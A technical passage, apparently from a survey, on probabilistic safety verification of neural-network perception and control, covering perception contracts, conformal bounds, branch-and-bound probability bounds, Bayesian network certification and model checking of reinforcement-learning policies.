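The limit can also depend on the state. Any error of up to 2 − |d| keeps the car in the range, so the limit is 2 metres at the centre of the lane and 1 metre at the edge of the range.

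### Perception contracts

A perception contract is a limit of this kind, written as a function M that assigns a set of outputs M(x) to each state x. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, require conformance and correctness. Conformance means that the network's output in state x lies in M(x) in every environment under consideration. Correctness means that the system meets its requirement even if the output can be any element of M(x). Together, these conditions imply that the real system meets its requirement. Peper and colleagues class this as assume-guarantee reasoning. Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder.

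Hsieh and colleagues start from the requirement that the car stay in the invariant. They divide the states into regions and fit a linear function in each, which predicts the network's typical output from the true value. This prediction is the centre of the set M(x), so the contract allows for a network that is consistently off to one side. A solver then looks for the nearest output that would lead the controller to take the car out of the invariant from some state in the region. The radius of the set is just below this distance. They test the network only after fixing the sets, by counting how many of its outputs fall inside them.

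In their two simulated case studies, this share was above 90% under some conditions, with fine regions and a narrow range of surroundings. The match was poor in other parts of the state space, which they attribute to a strict invariant that required the tracking error not to grow at any step. An output outside the set could therefore still be harmless if the controller recovered later. They also warn against reading the share as the probability that the car is safe, because they drew the test states uniformly and a real car doesn't visit all states equally often.

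### Landing by camera

Li and colleagues instead fit the contract to the network first and then check the system. In their main case study, a simulated aircraft approaches a runway from 2.3 kilometres away at a height of 120 metres. A neural network finds key points of the runway in the camera image, and a geometric algorithm computes the aircraft's position and orientation from them. The aircraft must stay within a series of boxes that shrink towards the touchdown point. The strength of the ambient light and the angle of the sun vary.

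The algorithm samples states and light conditions, runs the network, and fits sets M(x) that contain a chosen share of the outputs. It then computes all the states the aircraft could reach if every output lay in these sets. If any of these states are outside the boxes, the algorithm splits the set of starting positions, discards light conditions in which the network performs badly, and fits a new contract.

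The number of samples comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on the difference between a measured share and the true one. For the true share to be at most ε below the measured one, except with probability δ, it requires

n = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

samples. With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.001 this is about 34,500, and Li and colleagues used 40,000. After 12 rounds of refinement, 92.4% of the sampled outputs conformed to the contract, and the computed states stayed inside the boxes. Hoeffding's inequality assumes a contract chosen before the samples, while this one was fitted to them, so new simulations are a better check.

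The aircraft met the requirement in all 30 new landings under the remaining light conditions, but failed in 8 of 10 landings under discarded conditions. The discarded conditions included very dim light, very bright light, and a range of ordinary ambient light in which glare from the sun hid the runway. A designer would probably not have guessed this last range.

However, the proof requires every output to lie in the contract, and the target was only 90%. The 30 landings produced about 30,000 outputs, and about 410 of them, or 14 per landing, were outside the contract. One aircraft left the set of states that the analysis had computed, though it stayed within the boxes. The safe landings are therefore good experimental evidence, but the theorem doesn't cover them.

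A contract can also be used while the system is running. Given an output y, the system's possible true states are the states x for which M(x) contains y. *Refining Perception Contracts* suggests using this set, the preimage of the contract, to detect imminent violations, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses it in the first stage of a method for correcting a network's estimates.

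### Conformal prediction

To turn a bound on the error into a probability that the system is safe, one needs the probability that the bound holds. Conformal prediction starts from a chosen probability and finds the bound. In its split form, the analyst sets aside n examples that played no part in training, runs the network on them and sorts the errors by size. The bound for a new error is the one with rank

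k = (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up,

counting from the smallest. With n = 99 and δ = 0.05, this is 100 · 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest of the 99 errors.

If the new error comes from the same source as the 99 old errors, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined order. The probability that it is no larger than the 95th smallest old error is therefore 0.95, because this happens when it takes one of the first 95 places. Ties can only raise this probability. The argument doesn't depend on the shape of the error distribution or on how the network works, so the bound is valid even for a poor network, although it will be large.

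"Equally likely" assumes that the examples, including the new one, are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability distribution. Independent draws from a fixed distribution are exchangeable, but consecutive frames from a car driving into fog are not, because errors tend to be larger on the later frames.

If k exceeds n, there is no error of that rank, so the bound is infinite. A finite bound requires n ≥ 1/δ − 1, or at least 19 examples for δ = 0.05.

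The 95% is also an average over the old examples and the new one. Some sets of 99 examples contain mostly small errors and give a bound that is too low. With independent examples and continuous errors, about one set in forty gives a bound that covers less than 90% of new errors. A Clopper-Pearson interval separates these two sources of randomness, because its confidence level refers only to the choice of test data.

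### From one error to a whole run

A controller uses many estimates in a row, and one large error may be enough to cause an accident. Suppose the bounds must hold at all 50 steps of a run with probability 0.95. One way to ensure this is to compute a separate bound for each step and apply a union bound, which adds up the probabilities of failure. Each bound may then fail with probability at most 0.05/50 = 0.001, so the analyst needs at least 999 recorded runs. With exactly 999, the bound for each step is the largest error that any run made at that step.

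The other way is to score each run by its largest error over all 50 steps and apply conformal prediction to the scores. With 99 runs, the 95th smallest score bounds every error of a new run at once with probability 0.95. This requires only that the runs be exchangeable, so the errors within a run may depend on one another in any way.

The drawback is that the worst moment of a run determines the bound for every other moment. In *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems*, Waite, Geng and colleagues (2025) note that perception errors often depend on the system's state, for instance because images blur at high speed. They divide the states into M regions and score each run once per region, by its largest error there. Each region's bound fails with probability at most δ/M, so the probability that any of them fails is at most δ.

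Reachability analysis then starts from a set of initial states and computes, for each later time step, a set containing every state the system could reach if all the errors stayed within their bounds. The system can leave these sets only if an earlier error exceeded its bound, which happens with probability at most δ. If none of the sets contains an unsafe state, the system is therefore safe with probability at least 1 − δ.

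They test the method on the mountain car, where the controller receives the car's true velocity and an estimate of its position from images. They recorded 4,000 runs of up to 90 steps, and used 500 to choose the regions, 1,500 to compute the bounds and 2,000 for testing. With seven regions and δ = 0.05, the bound in a region that every run visits is the tenth-largest of 1,500 scores.

With a single bound for all positions, the largest reachable set was 0.939 wide, more than half of the 1.8-unit track, so it barely narrowed down where the car would be. With seven regions, the largest set was 0.115 wide. An existing method that varies the bound with time instead of position gave 0.225.

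In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) later tuned the time-based method better, reducing its width to 0.177. Their own method also took longer, 256 hours of computation compared with 48, because it has to split any reachable set that overlaps several regions and follow each part separately.

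Another experiment used a small racing car that takes a corner using laser distance measurements. Regional and time-based bounds gave nearly equal results. The total area of the reachable sets was 2.456 square metres with regional bounds and 2.469 with the best time-based bounds, and the verified distance from the walls was about 21 and 20 centimetres, respectively. The regional bounds held in 97.5% of test runs, more than the required 95%, probably because the union bound over regions is conservative. Regional bounds therefore help most when the error depends strongly on the state and different runs can reach the same state at different times.

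### When the controller changes the data

In a closed loop, the network's errors influence which states the system visits, and these states influence the next errors. Suppose engineers record TaxiNet's errors while a pilot keeps the plane on the centre line. Once the network steers the plane, its mistakes take the plane towards the edges, where the network's estimates are much less accurate. The new errors are not exchangeable with the recorded ones, even if the airport and the weather are the same.

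Waite and colleagues avoid this by recording every run with the same network and controller that they want to verify. The recorded runs and future runs then have the same distribution, provided their starting positions and surroundings do too. The test images had a kind of blur that was absent from the network's training data, but this doesn't affect the guarantee, since the recorded runs contained the same blur. If the engineers change the controller, for example because verification failed, they have to record new runs. Waite and colleagues leave using data from a different controller to future work.

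As with the simulated waypoint agent, successful runs are also direct evidence of safety. If 4,000 runs with the final controller all met the requirement, the Clopper-Pearson formula would put the failure probability below 0.1% with 95% confidence, whereas the conformal analysis allows 5%. The reachable sets also provide other information, such as how close the car can come to a wall, and can help a monitor or planner while the system is running.

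The problem is harder if the bound affects the controller. In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025), a shield uses conformal sets of possible states to block risky actions, but the calibration data come from an unshielded system that acts at random. The shield changes which states occur, so once it is in use, the sets may no longer contain the true state with the chosen probability. Scarbro and colleagues propose collecting new data with the shield in place, recalibrating and repeating. But each round changes the shield again, and they leave open whether the procedure leads to the guarantee they want.

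### Modelling the images themselves

Contracts and conformal bounds both rely on recorded outputs. A third approach bounds the images the camera can produce and then computes the network's outputs for them. Many verification methods let each pixel of a given image vary by a small amount, but this works poorly for a moving camera. If the camera shifts slightly, a white lane marking moves and some pixels change from black to white. A limit on each pixel wide enough to allow this would also allow images that no camera could take.

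Waite and colleagues cite 2022 work by Katz and others that uses a generative network, which learns from example pictures to produce new ones. Its inputs are the state and a few numbers that represent everything else that can vary in the picture. It is connected to the perception network to form one larger network that computes an estimate from these inputs. A verification program can then bound the estimate for whole ranges of states and appearances, including combinations that never occurred in a test. Hsieh and colleagues describe a related design, in which a simpler network learns to compute the estimate from the state and the environment without producing an image.

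The result holds only for pictures that the generative network can produce, so if the network never learned to draw glare, the proof does not cover pictures with glare. Waite and colleagues question whether such models are valid for the real world, and add that verification tools are difficult to scale to individual pixels, especially in a closed loop.

Instead of learning the images, one can model them with optics. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) describes how the image changes with the state, using geometric transformations whose effects can be bounded, and proves that the resulting reachable sets are sound. Li and colleagues mention a similar analysis of a landing system that uses the geometry of perspective. They say it gives strong guarantees but takes expertise to build and fits only one application.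 Physical models also tend to omit messy effects, such as reflected laser beams.

### Bounds compared with distributions

A bound on whole runs can reveal dangers that a Markov chain with independent errors does not capture. In the fog example, testers can score each five-frame run by its longest streak of misses. Since 5.9% of runs score five, the 95% bound will also be five with enough calibration runs, and the analysis will correctly show that the car may crash.

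But a bound leaves out how often the errors within it occur. The analysis treats an error that occurs once in a thousand steps as if it could occur at every step, and always in the worst direction. It also counts every run that contains an error outside the bound as a failure. In the crossing example, if the bound is "no error on the approach", the analysis can only show that the crash probability is at most 0.05. The Markov chain gives 0.01, because it includes the car's chance to recover.

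The difference is greatest for rare failures. An analyst using conformal prediction alone would need at least 999,999 calibration runs to show that a run leaves its bounds with probability at most one in a million. A Markov chain can produce probabilities this small by multiplying error rates estimated from a few hundred images, provided it models how the errors depend on one another.

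## Computing the output distribution from the network itself

Some networks receive only a few numbers instead of an image. The networks of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for crewless aircraft, have five inputs, among them the speeds of the two aircraft and the distance between them. Analysts can write down a probability distribution for five such numbers, which they can't do for camera images, and then calculate from the weights how probable each output is. If X is a random input and S the set of acceptable outputs, they want to know

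p = Pr( f(X) ∈ S ).

A Markov model can use such a probability directly. Suppose a state fixes the true distance and speeds, and the engineers know how noisy the sensors are. Then the noise and the network's weights determine Pr(y | s), so the engineers don't have to collect labelled test data for that state.

### Sampling

The simplest method is to draw n random inputs, run the network on each and count the acceptable outputs. Sivaramakrishnan, Kalagarla and colleagues (2024), in *SAVER*, choose n with the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality. For an error of at most ε in either direction, except with probability β, it gives almost the same formula as Hoeffding's inequality:

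n = ln(2/β) / (2ε²).

With ε = 0.01 and β = 0.001, which is a confidence level of 0.999, n is about 38,000. This number does not depend on the size of the network or the number of inputs. The inequality also bounds the error of a whole distribution function at once. If each output is reduced to a single number, such as its distance from the acceptable set, the same samples can be used to estimate, for every threshold, the probability that this number stays below it.

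A yes-or-no question can take far fewer samples. If the requirement is p ≥ 0.9 and the first 66 samples are all acceptable, the analyst can stop, because a network with a lower p would produce such a run with probability below 0.001. *Scalable Quantitative Verification For Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a method that is also meant to save samples on such questions, by varying the parameters of the statistical bounds as it runs. To show at the same confidence that failures have a probability below one in a million, however, the analyst still needs about 6.9 million samples without a failure.

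### Splitting the input space

A bound from sampling has a small probability of being wrong. For critical uses such as medicine and autonomous flight, Boetius, Leue and Sutter prefer bounds that are certain to hold (*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, 2024). Their method divides the input space into boxes and tries to prove for each box that the network's outputs are all acceptable or all unacceptable.

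A network with a single neuron is enough to show how this works. Let

y = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1),

where x₁ and x₂ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, and let the requirement be y ≤ 0.5. For the whole square of inputs, x₁ + x₂ − 1 lies between −1 and 1, so y lies between 0 and 1. This range includes both acceptable and unacceptable outputs, and the first bounds on p are therefore 0 and 1.

Next, we cut the square into quarters. In the three quarters where at least one input is below 0.5, x₁ + x₂ is at most 1.5, so y is at most 0.5. These quarters are safe, and their total probability is 0.75. In the last quarter, where both inputs exceed 0.5, y can still be anything from 0 to 1. The bounds on p are now [0.75, 1].

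Cutting the undecided quarter into four gives squares with probability 0.0625 each. The lowest square, where both inputs are at most 0.75, is safe. In the highest square, both inputs are at least 0.75, so y exceeds 0.5 everywhere except at one corner point, which has probability zero. The other two squares remain undecided. The lower bound rises to 0.75 + 0.0625 = 0.8125, and the upper bound falls to 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375. The true value is 0.875, because the unacceptable inputs form a triangle with area 0.125.

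Each further round halves the gap between the bounds and doubles the number of undecided squares, which lie along the edge of the triangle. Getting the gap below 0.01 takes four more rounds and leaves 32 undecided squares. With more inputs the count grows much faster, since halving every side of a box with n inputs produces 2ⁿ smaller boxes. That is 32 boxes for ACAS Xu, but for a small colour image with 3,072 values the number has 925 digits.

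For a network with several layers, the program has to compute the range of outputs layer by layer. Plain interval arithmetic does this poorly. *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks* (Goubault and Putot, 2024) gives an example with x₁ between −2 and 2 and x₂ between −1 and 1. Both x₁ − x₂ and x₁ + x₂ can reach 3, but not at the same time, because the first requires x₂ = −1 and the second x₂ = 1. Interval arithmetic computes each range separately, so it passes the impossible pair (3, 3) on to the next layer. Boetius and colleagues use CROWN, which bounds the network's output between two linear functions of the input and so preserves much of the dependence between such values.

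Their program always works next on the boxes with the largest probability. Its bounds are valid at every moment, so a user can stop it at any time. For one ACAS Xu network, with six layers of 50 neurons, it bounded the share of inputs that violate a standard safety property:

| Computing time | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds | 0.17% | 2.92% |
| 1 minute | 0.61% | 2.26% |
| 1 hour | 1.12% | 1.75% |

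An older exact program took almost nine hours to find the true share, 1.43%. By the formula above, 3.8 million samples would estimate it to within 0.1 percentage points at confidence 0.999, and a computer can run so small a network that many times in seconds. The exact computation removes only the sampling error. The study also assumes that all inputs in the tested range are equally likely, which isn't true of real air traffic, so 1.43% isn't the failure rate of actual flights. An error in the assumed distribution could easily matter more than the one-in-a-thousand chance that the sampled estimate is off by more than 0.1 percentage points.

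Rounding errors are a smaller source of uncertainty. The proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and Boetius and colleagues do not account for the resulting errors. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem in ordinary yes-or-no verification. The organisers had to revise their rules because an input very close to the limit can violate a requirement on one computer and satisfy it on another.

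### How large a network can be

The problem is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a logical formula. In practice, the number of inputs matters most for methods that split the input space. Boetius and colleagues tested their program on networks that predict from census data whether a person earns more than 50,000 dollars. The program had to check that the network gives a positive answer about equally often for both sexes, which requires bounds on several probabilities at once. It finished within 30 minutes with seven inputs but exceeded the one-hour limit with eight. With four inputs, even a layer of 10,000 neurons made little difference to the running time. However, Boetius and colleagues caution that the larger networks were no more accurate than small ones, so the boundary between their two answers may have been just as simple.

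Choosing better places to split the input space can speed up verification. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) sample inputs to find roughly where the outputs stop being acceptable, then split the space along this boundary. For one ACAS Xu network, they proved in 47 seconds that the probability of a safe output is at least 0.985, while a program that always halved the longest side of a box had not finished after two hours. But for a simulated rocket lander with nine inputs, the gap between their upper and lower bounds ranged from 0.08 to 0.65, depending on the network and the property, and the widest of these gaps is too large to be of much use.

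*BaB-prob* (Wang and Tsiotras, 2025) splits on neurons instead of inputs. Most neurons in the paper's networks compute max(0, z), where z is a weighted sum of the neuron's inputs. Such a neuron is linear as long as z keeps its sign, so the program considers z ≥ 0 and z < 0 separately, then splits on more neurons until the bounds are tight enough. It has to split only neurons whose z can change sign, and often only a few of those.

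The resulting regions are no longer boxes, so their probabilities are hard to calculate. Boetius and colleagues had identified this as the obstacle to splitting on neurons. Wang and Tsiotras estimate the probabilities by sampling, so their results hold only with a certain confidence level, which is above 0.9999 in nearly all cases.

The neuron-splitting program can handle considerably larger problems. On images with 3,072 input values, it settled every test case within two minutes for a network with ten hidden layers of 1,024 neurons. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have five inputs, the input-splitting program of Boetius and colleagues did better, settling 92% of cases compared with 48% for the neuron-splitting program.

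The larger network has about 12.6 million weights, and a language model with 100 billion weights would be about 8,000 times as large. The tests also checked only whether an image that the network classifies correctly keeps its label with probability at least 0.95 when small random noise changes the pixels. A positive result doesn't cover other images of the same scene, so it can't replace a row of TaxiNet's confusion matrix. Sampling is the only method in this group that still works for the largest models, because it only requires running the network.

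### Inputs with an uncertain distribution

Engineers may know only that a sensor's noise has an average between −1 and 1, or that a value lies in a certain range half the time. Goubault and Putot represent such knowledge by a Dempster-Shafer structure, a list of sets with a probability for each. A set's probability may be distributed in any way within the set. As with the regions in the parking maze, adding up the probabilities of the sets entirely within an event gives the lower bound on the event's probability, and adding up those of all sets that overlap it gives the upper bound.

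In the example with one neuron, suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent and each is equally likely to lie in [0, 0.5] or [0.5, 1], but its distribution within each half is unknown. The four combinations are the four quarters of the square, so p lies in [0.75, 1], as it did after the first split. This time, further splitting doesn't narrow this interval, because p is 0.75 if every value in the upper half is exactly 1, and p is 1 if every such value is exactly 0.5.

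If it is also unknown whether x₁ and x₂ are independent, the range grows again. They could both be high with any probability from 0 to 0.5, so p could be as low as 0.5.

Goubault and Putot carry such a structure through a network using zonotopes instead of boxes. Zonotopes are shapes that encode linear relations between variables. In their small test network, one output reaches its limit with probability 0.25. With each input divided into 1,000 pieces, boxes gave a range of [0.062, 0.502] for this probability, and zonotopes gave [0.25, 0.251].

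On an ACAS Xu network, the method proved in 46 seconds that the probability of a violation is at most 0.02. ProbStar, an earlier tool, took 207 seconds to prove a bound of 0.053. ProbStar then took 24 minutes to work through all cases and found a probability of 0.00002, so even the 0.02 bound was about a thousand times too high. The zonotope version also requires independent inputs. *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification* (Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot, 2026) develops the theory for inputs whose dependence is only partly known.

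### Confidence and calibration

So far the weights were fixed and the uncertainty lay in the input. Many networks also output a measure of their own uncertainty. A classifier usually computes a score zᵢ for each class and converts the scores into numbers that add up to 1 with the softmax function,

qᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ).

Softmax turns scores of 3, 1 and 0 into a confidence of 0.84 in the first class. Doubling all the scores raises this to 0.98 without changing the label. Two networks can therefore make the same mistakes with very different confidence, and softmax does not ensure that either network's confidence matches how often it is correct.

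A network is calibrated if it is right in a fraction c of the cases where it reports confidence c. Developers can check this on test images, and often improve it by dividing all scores by a constant chosen on held-out data. A common summary is the expected calibration error, which is calculated by grouping cases by confidence and averaging the gap between mean confidence and accuracy across groups, weighted by group size.

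Good calibration on average is a weak property. If TaxiNet had given every image a confidence of 0.70, its overall accuracy for heading, it would have had almost no calibration error, even though it was right almost twice as often for planes heading left as for planes heading right.

In a Markov chain, such a confidence can make the system look safer than it is. In the crossing example, the network errs with probability 0.05 on the approach and 0.2 when the car is late. If the test set contains four approach images for every late one, the average accuracy is 0.92, and a network that always outputs a confidence of 0.92 is calibrated. An analyst who used the corresponding error probability of 0.08 in both states would calculate a crash probability of 0.08 · 0.08 = 0.0064, while the true probability is 0.05 · 0.2 = 0.01.

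The confidence would have to be calibrated within each state to be safe to use in the chain. Checking this requires labelled images from every state, as building a confusion matrix does, and must be repeated if the surroundings change. Conformal prediction has a similar weakness because its coverage is also an average.

### Ensembles

Another way to measure uncertainty is to train several networks on the same task from different random starting weights, average their outputs, and measure how much they disagree, which the average alone doesn't show. If five networks all give a probability of 0.5 that an image contains a pedestrian, the image is probably ambiguous. If some give 0.98 and others 0.02, the training data probably did not determine how to classify images of this kind, and more data could help. These two cases can't be distinguished from a single network's output of 0.5.

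Agreement among the five networks is limited evidence that they are right. If no training image contained glare, all five may confidently make the same mistake on a picture with glare. Because their errors are not independent, an analyst can't multiply the five miss rates to get the ensemble's miss rate and must measure the ensemble directly. Formally, the ensemble is one network with fixed weights, five times as large, so the methods for fixed weights also apply to it.

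### Bayesian weights

A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single value for each. Its designers choose a prior distribution, which is updated with the training data to give a posterior. The network predicts by averaging the outputs from many sets of weights, much like an ensemble.

Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2020), in *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks*, define the probabilistic safety of such a network for a region T of inputs and a set S of safe outputs. With f^w for the network with weights w, it is

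P_safe(T, S) = the posterior probability of all w for which f^w(x) ∈ S for every x in T.

The weights are now random, and the analysis assumes the worst-case input. A value of 0.95 means that a network drawn from the posterior has a 95% chance of being safe on the whole region, not that 95% of the inputs are safe.

Boxes of safe weights give a lower bound on P_safe. For example, let f(x) = w₁x + w₂, let T be the inputs from 0 to 1, and let an output be safe if it is at most 1. Suppose the posterior makes w₁ and w₂ independent and uniform between 0 and 1. The largest output for any input in T is w₁ + w₂. If both weights are at most 0.5, this sum is at most 1, so the box [0, 0.5] × [0, 0.5] is safe. Its probability is 0.25, so P_safe ≥ 0.25. The boxes [0, 0.25] × [0.5, 0.75] and [0.5, 0.75] × [0, 0.25] are also safe and raise the bound to 0.375. Adding smaller boxes would bring the bound closer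 to the true value, 0.5.

For a real network, the program in *Adversarial Robustness Certification for Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Wicker, Patane and colleagues (2023), draws a set of weights from the posterior and builds a box around it. It computes the range of outputs over all inputs in T and all weights in the box, and keeps the box if this range lies inside S. The bound is the sum of the probabilities of the boxes it keeps, with a correction if they overlap.

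The number of weights is a serious obstacle. If the posterior treats the weights as independent, the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of each weight's interval. An interval of three standard deviations on either side of the mean contains 99.7% of a normal distribution, but with 1,000 weights the product is only 0.07. With 10,000 weights, a single box with a probability of 0.95 would have to extend about 4.6 standard deviations in each direction. A box that wide often allows such a large range of outputs that the program can't prove it safe.

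Sampling avoids this problem too. In *Statistical Guarantees for the Robustness of Bayesian Neural Networks*, Cardelli, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2019) draw weights from the posterior and apply an ordinary verifier to each resulting network. The share of networks that pass estimates the probability of safety, with a chosen error and confidence level. Each sample requires a formal proof, and 38,000 proofs could take very long, so the method stops as soon as it has enough results.

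### From one prediction to a whole run

Engineers also use Bayesian neural networks to learn how a robot or vehicle moves. The network predicts the next state from the current state and an action, and repeated predictions give a whole run. In *Certification of Iterative Predictions in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2021) compute lower bounds on the probability that such a run meets a reach-avoid requirement, which means reaching a goal while avoiding unsafe states.

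The calculation resembles value iteration. The program divides the states into cells and works backwards from the goal. Let v_k(q) be the lower bound for cell q with k steps left. It is 1 for cells in the goal, 0 for unsafe cells, and 0 for all other cells when no steps are left. In simplified form, the bound for every other cell is

v_k(q) = Σ Pr(Hᵢ) · (the smallest v_{k−1} among the cells that Hᵢ can lead to from q),

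summed over separate boxes of weights Hᵢ. Suppose that weights with a probability of 0.9 take every state in cell A to cell B, and that weights with a probability of 0.95 take every state in B to the goal. The bound for B is then 0.95, and for A it is 0.9 · 0.95 = 0.855. The remaining weights count as failures, whether they are dangerous or merely unproven.

Wicker and colleagues report certificates for problems with more than ten dimensions and also use the bound to search for better policies. *Probabilistic Reach-Avoid for Bayesian Neural Networks*, by Wicker, Laurenti and colleagues (2023), develops the same approach and describes its bound as conservative.

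The multiplication implies that the model draws new weights at every step, but a real vehicle obeys the same laws of motion throughout a run. Suppose 99% of the posterior describes a vehicle that is always safe, and 1% a vehicle that crashes at once. The probability of surviving 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 if the weights are redrawn at each step, but 0.99 if they are drawn once for the whole run. As with the detector in fog, the opposite error is possible when a crash requires several bad predictions in a row. The bound is then still conservative for the model, but it may overstate the safety of the vehicle.

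### What the posterior leaves out

All these certificates concern the posterior, which depends on the prior. Suppose the only unknown is the miss rate of a detector that has missed nothing in 100 images. If every miss rate was equally plausible beforehand, the expected rate is now 1/102, or about 1%. If the prior was as favourable as another 1,000 images without a miss, the expected rate is 1/1,102, or about 0.09%. Engineers may have reasons to prefer one prior for a miss rate, but it is much harder to choose a prior for a single weight among a million.

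The exact posterior of a large network is also too complex to compute, so programs replace it with a simpler distribution, often one in which every weight is normal and independent of the others. This can greatly understate the uncertainty. For example, if the data determine the sum of two weights precisely but their difference only loosely, the weights might have a correlation of −0.99. Variational inference, the usual fitting method, then gives the difference a standard deviation that is a tenth of its true value, and an output that depends on the difference looks ten times as certain as it should. A certificate can therefore be a correct proof about the approximation but give a probability of safety that is far too high for the exact posterior.

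## Neural networks that choose the actions

A neural network can also choose the actions itself, instead of supplying estimates to a separate controller. Engineers usually train such a network by reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions, receives numerical rewards and adjusts its weights to increase them. A high average reward doesn't rule out dangerous behaviour in some states, so engineers still have to check the trained network against a requirement.

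In a Markov decision process, such a network is a policy, and fixing the policy leaves a Markov chain. Let π(a | s) be the probability that the network picks action a in state s. The chain's transition probabilities are

P_π(s, s′) = Σ π(a | s) · P(s, a, s′), summed over all actions a.

If the network always picks the same action in a state, the sum has only one term. If it draws its actions at random, its own probabilities combine with those of the environment. Gross and Spieker, in *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies*, give an example in which the policy picks UP with probability 0.3 and DOWN with probability 0.7. UP leads to state B with probability 0.2 and to C with 0.8, while DOWN leads to C with 0.4 and to D with 0.6. The chain therefore moves to

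B with probability 0.3 · 0.2 = 0.06

C with probability 0.3 · 0.8 + 0.7 · 0.4 = 0.52

D with probability 0.7 · 0.6 = 0.42.

The program builds the chain by running the network in the initial state, adding every state that the chosen actions can lead to, and repeating this for each new state until no more appear. Storm then computes the probability that the requirement is met. The program needs only the network's outputs, so the number of layers and neurons doesn't matter. However, there must be finitely many states and actions, and the policy may depend only on the present state.

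This procedure leaves out states that the policy never reaches. It can leave out few states when the policy samples its actions at random, because softmax gives every action a positive probability. In all four of Gross and Spieker's tests, the chain had as many states as the full MDP.

An older shortcut follows only the most likely action in each state. Gross and Spieker tried it on a simplified version of Crazy Climber, a video game in which the player climbs a wall and dodges falling objects. The shortcut gave a collision probability of 0, while the chain for the actual policy gave 1. Because the query had no time limit, even a very small chance of a bad move could cause this difference. In another game, with a query limited to 100 steps, both methods gave 0.84.

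### When one region gets several actions

The angle of a pole or the height of an aircraft can take infinitely many values, so the program can't run the network in every state. It has to divide the states into regions, and the network may choose different actions in different parts of a region. Two papers from 2020 and 2021 handled this by treating the network's possible choices within a region as nondeterministic.

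Bacci and Parker, in *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, study networks that always choose the same action in a given state but control faulty equipment. In their tests, the motor carries out an action twice with probability 0.2. To find where in a box-shaped region the network picks action a, they add a layer whose output is negative if the network picks a and positive if it doesn't. They then bound this output and keep halving the box until the bounds determine the sign in each part, much as Boetius and colleagues later did.

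Suppose a box contains all pole angles from −2 to 2 degrees, and the network pushes left below zero and right above it. The box becomes one state of an MDP with two options, one for each half. Under each option, the probability is 0.8 for a single push and 0.2 for a double push. The model does not specify which half the pole is in, so the analysis assumes the worse option. The MDP's maximum failure probability is therefore an upper bound on the failure probability from every starting angle in the box.

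Bacci and Parker tested the method on a pendulum with two state variables and on a pole balanced on a cart, which has four. The networks had three layers of 64 neurons. For some starting states, the method proved that the pendulum can't fail within seven steps. That is short compared with the training episodes, which lasted up to 1,000 steps. But the pendulum's MDP already had about 160,000 states, and 225,000 after the program split the riskiest starting boxes further. The method gives no lower bounds on the probability of failure, so a high upper bound can mean either a dangerous network or boxes that are too large.

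Katz, Julian and colleagues (2021), in *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, simplify the treatment of each region, which they call a cell. If the network picks an action anywhere in a cell, the analysis allows that action everywhere in the cell. Let A(c) be the set of these actions for cell c, and let pᵢ be the probability of outcome i, such as a particular acceleration. The upper bound on the failure probability satisfies

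x(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · (the largest x(c′) among the cells that outcome i can reach from c).

As in the set-valued MDPs of Gracia and Lahijanian, the probability of each outcome can go only to cells which that outcome can reach.

Their main test is a collision-avoidance system loosely based on ACAS X, the family to which ACAS Xu belongs. Networks with five hidden layers of 25 neurons choose among nine instructions to the pilot, for instance to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The system must avoid near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. In the model, the pilot responds a second late and, after any instruction to manoeuvre, accelerates the wrong way 20% of the time.

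The size of the cells had a very large effect on the bounds. Those below are for a simplified version, with 40 seconds to go, where the other aircraft descends at a fixed 90 feet per second.

| Where the program splits cells | Cells | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Where the network's choice varies | 340,000 | 1.0 |
| Also where the risk of possible next cells differs by more than 0.1 | 2.3 million | 0.372 |
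| The same, with a threshold of 0.005 | 8.9 million | 0.0305 |
| Also where the risk of possible actions differs by more than 0.005 | 12 million | 0.0268 |

After the initial splitting, most of the remaining looseness came from the aircraft's motion, not from uncertainty about the network's choice.

For the full model, Katz and colleagues proved that the probability of a near collision is at most 0.0473 if both aircraft start in level flight 40 seconds before they lose horizontal separation, and at most 0.0605 from the worst starting state. The calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores. Simulations gave somewhat lower probabilities with the same pattern. Every run of the model is an encounter in which the aircraft lose horizontal separation, so these figures aren't rates per flight. The analysis also exposed an error in the way the networks had been generated. Like other methods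 that split the input space, this one doesn't suit networks that act directly on camera images.

If a network draws its actions at random, their probabilities can vary within a region. Bacci (2021) represents this variation with interval MDPs in *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*. If the probability of UP in the earlier example lay between 0.2 and 0.4 across a region, the probability of moving to B would lie between 0.04 and 0.08. The program splits any region in which an action's probability varies by more than a set limit. A stricter limit gives tighter intervals, but in Bacci's illustration the number of regions grows exponentially. Regions with sloping sides reduce this number because they can follow the boundary between the network's choices more closely than boxes.

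### Certificates instead of regions

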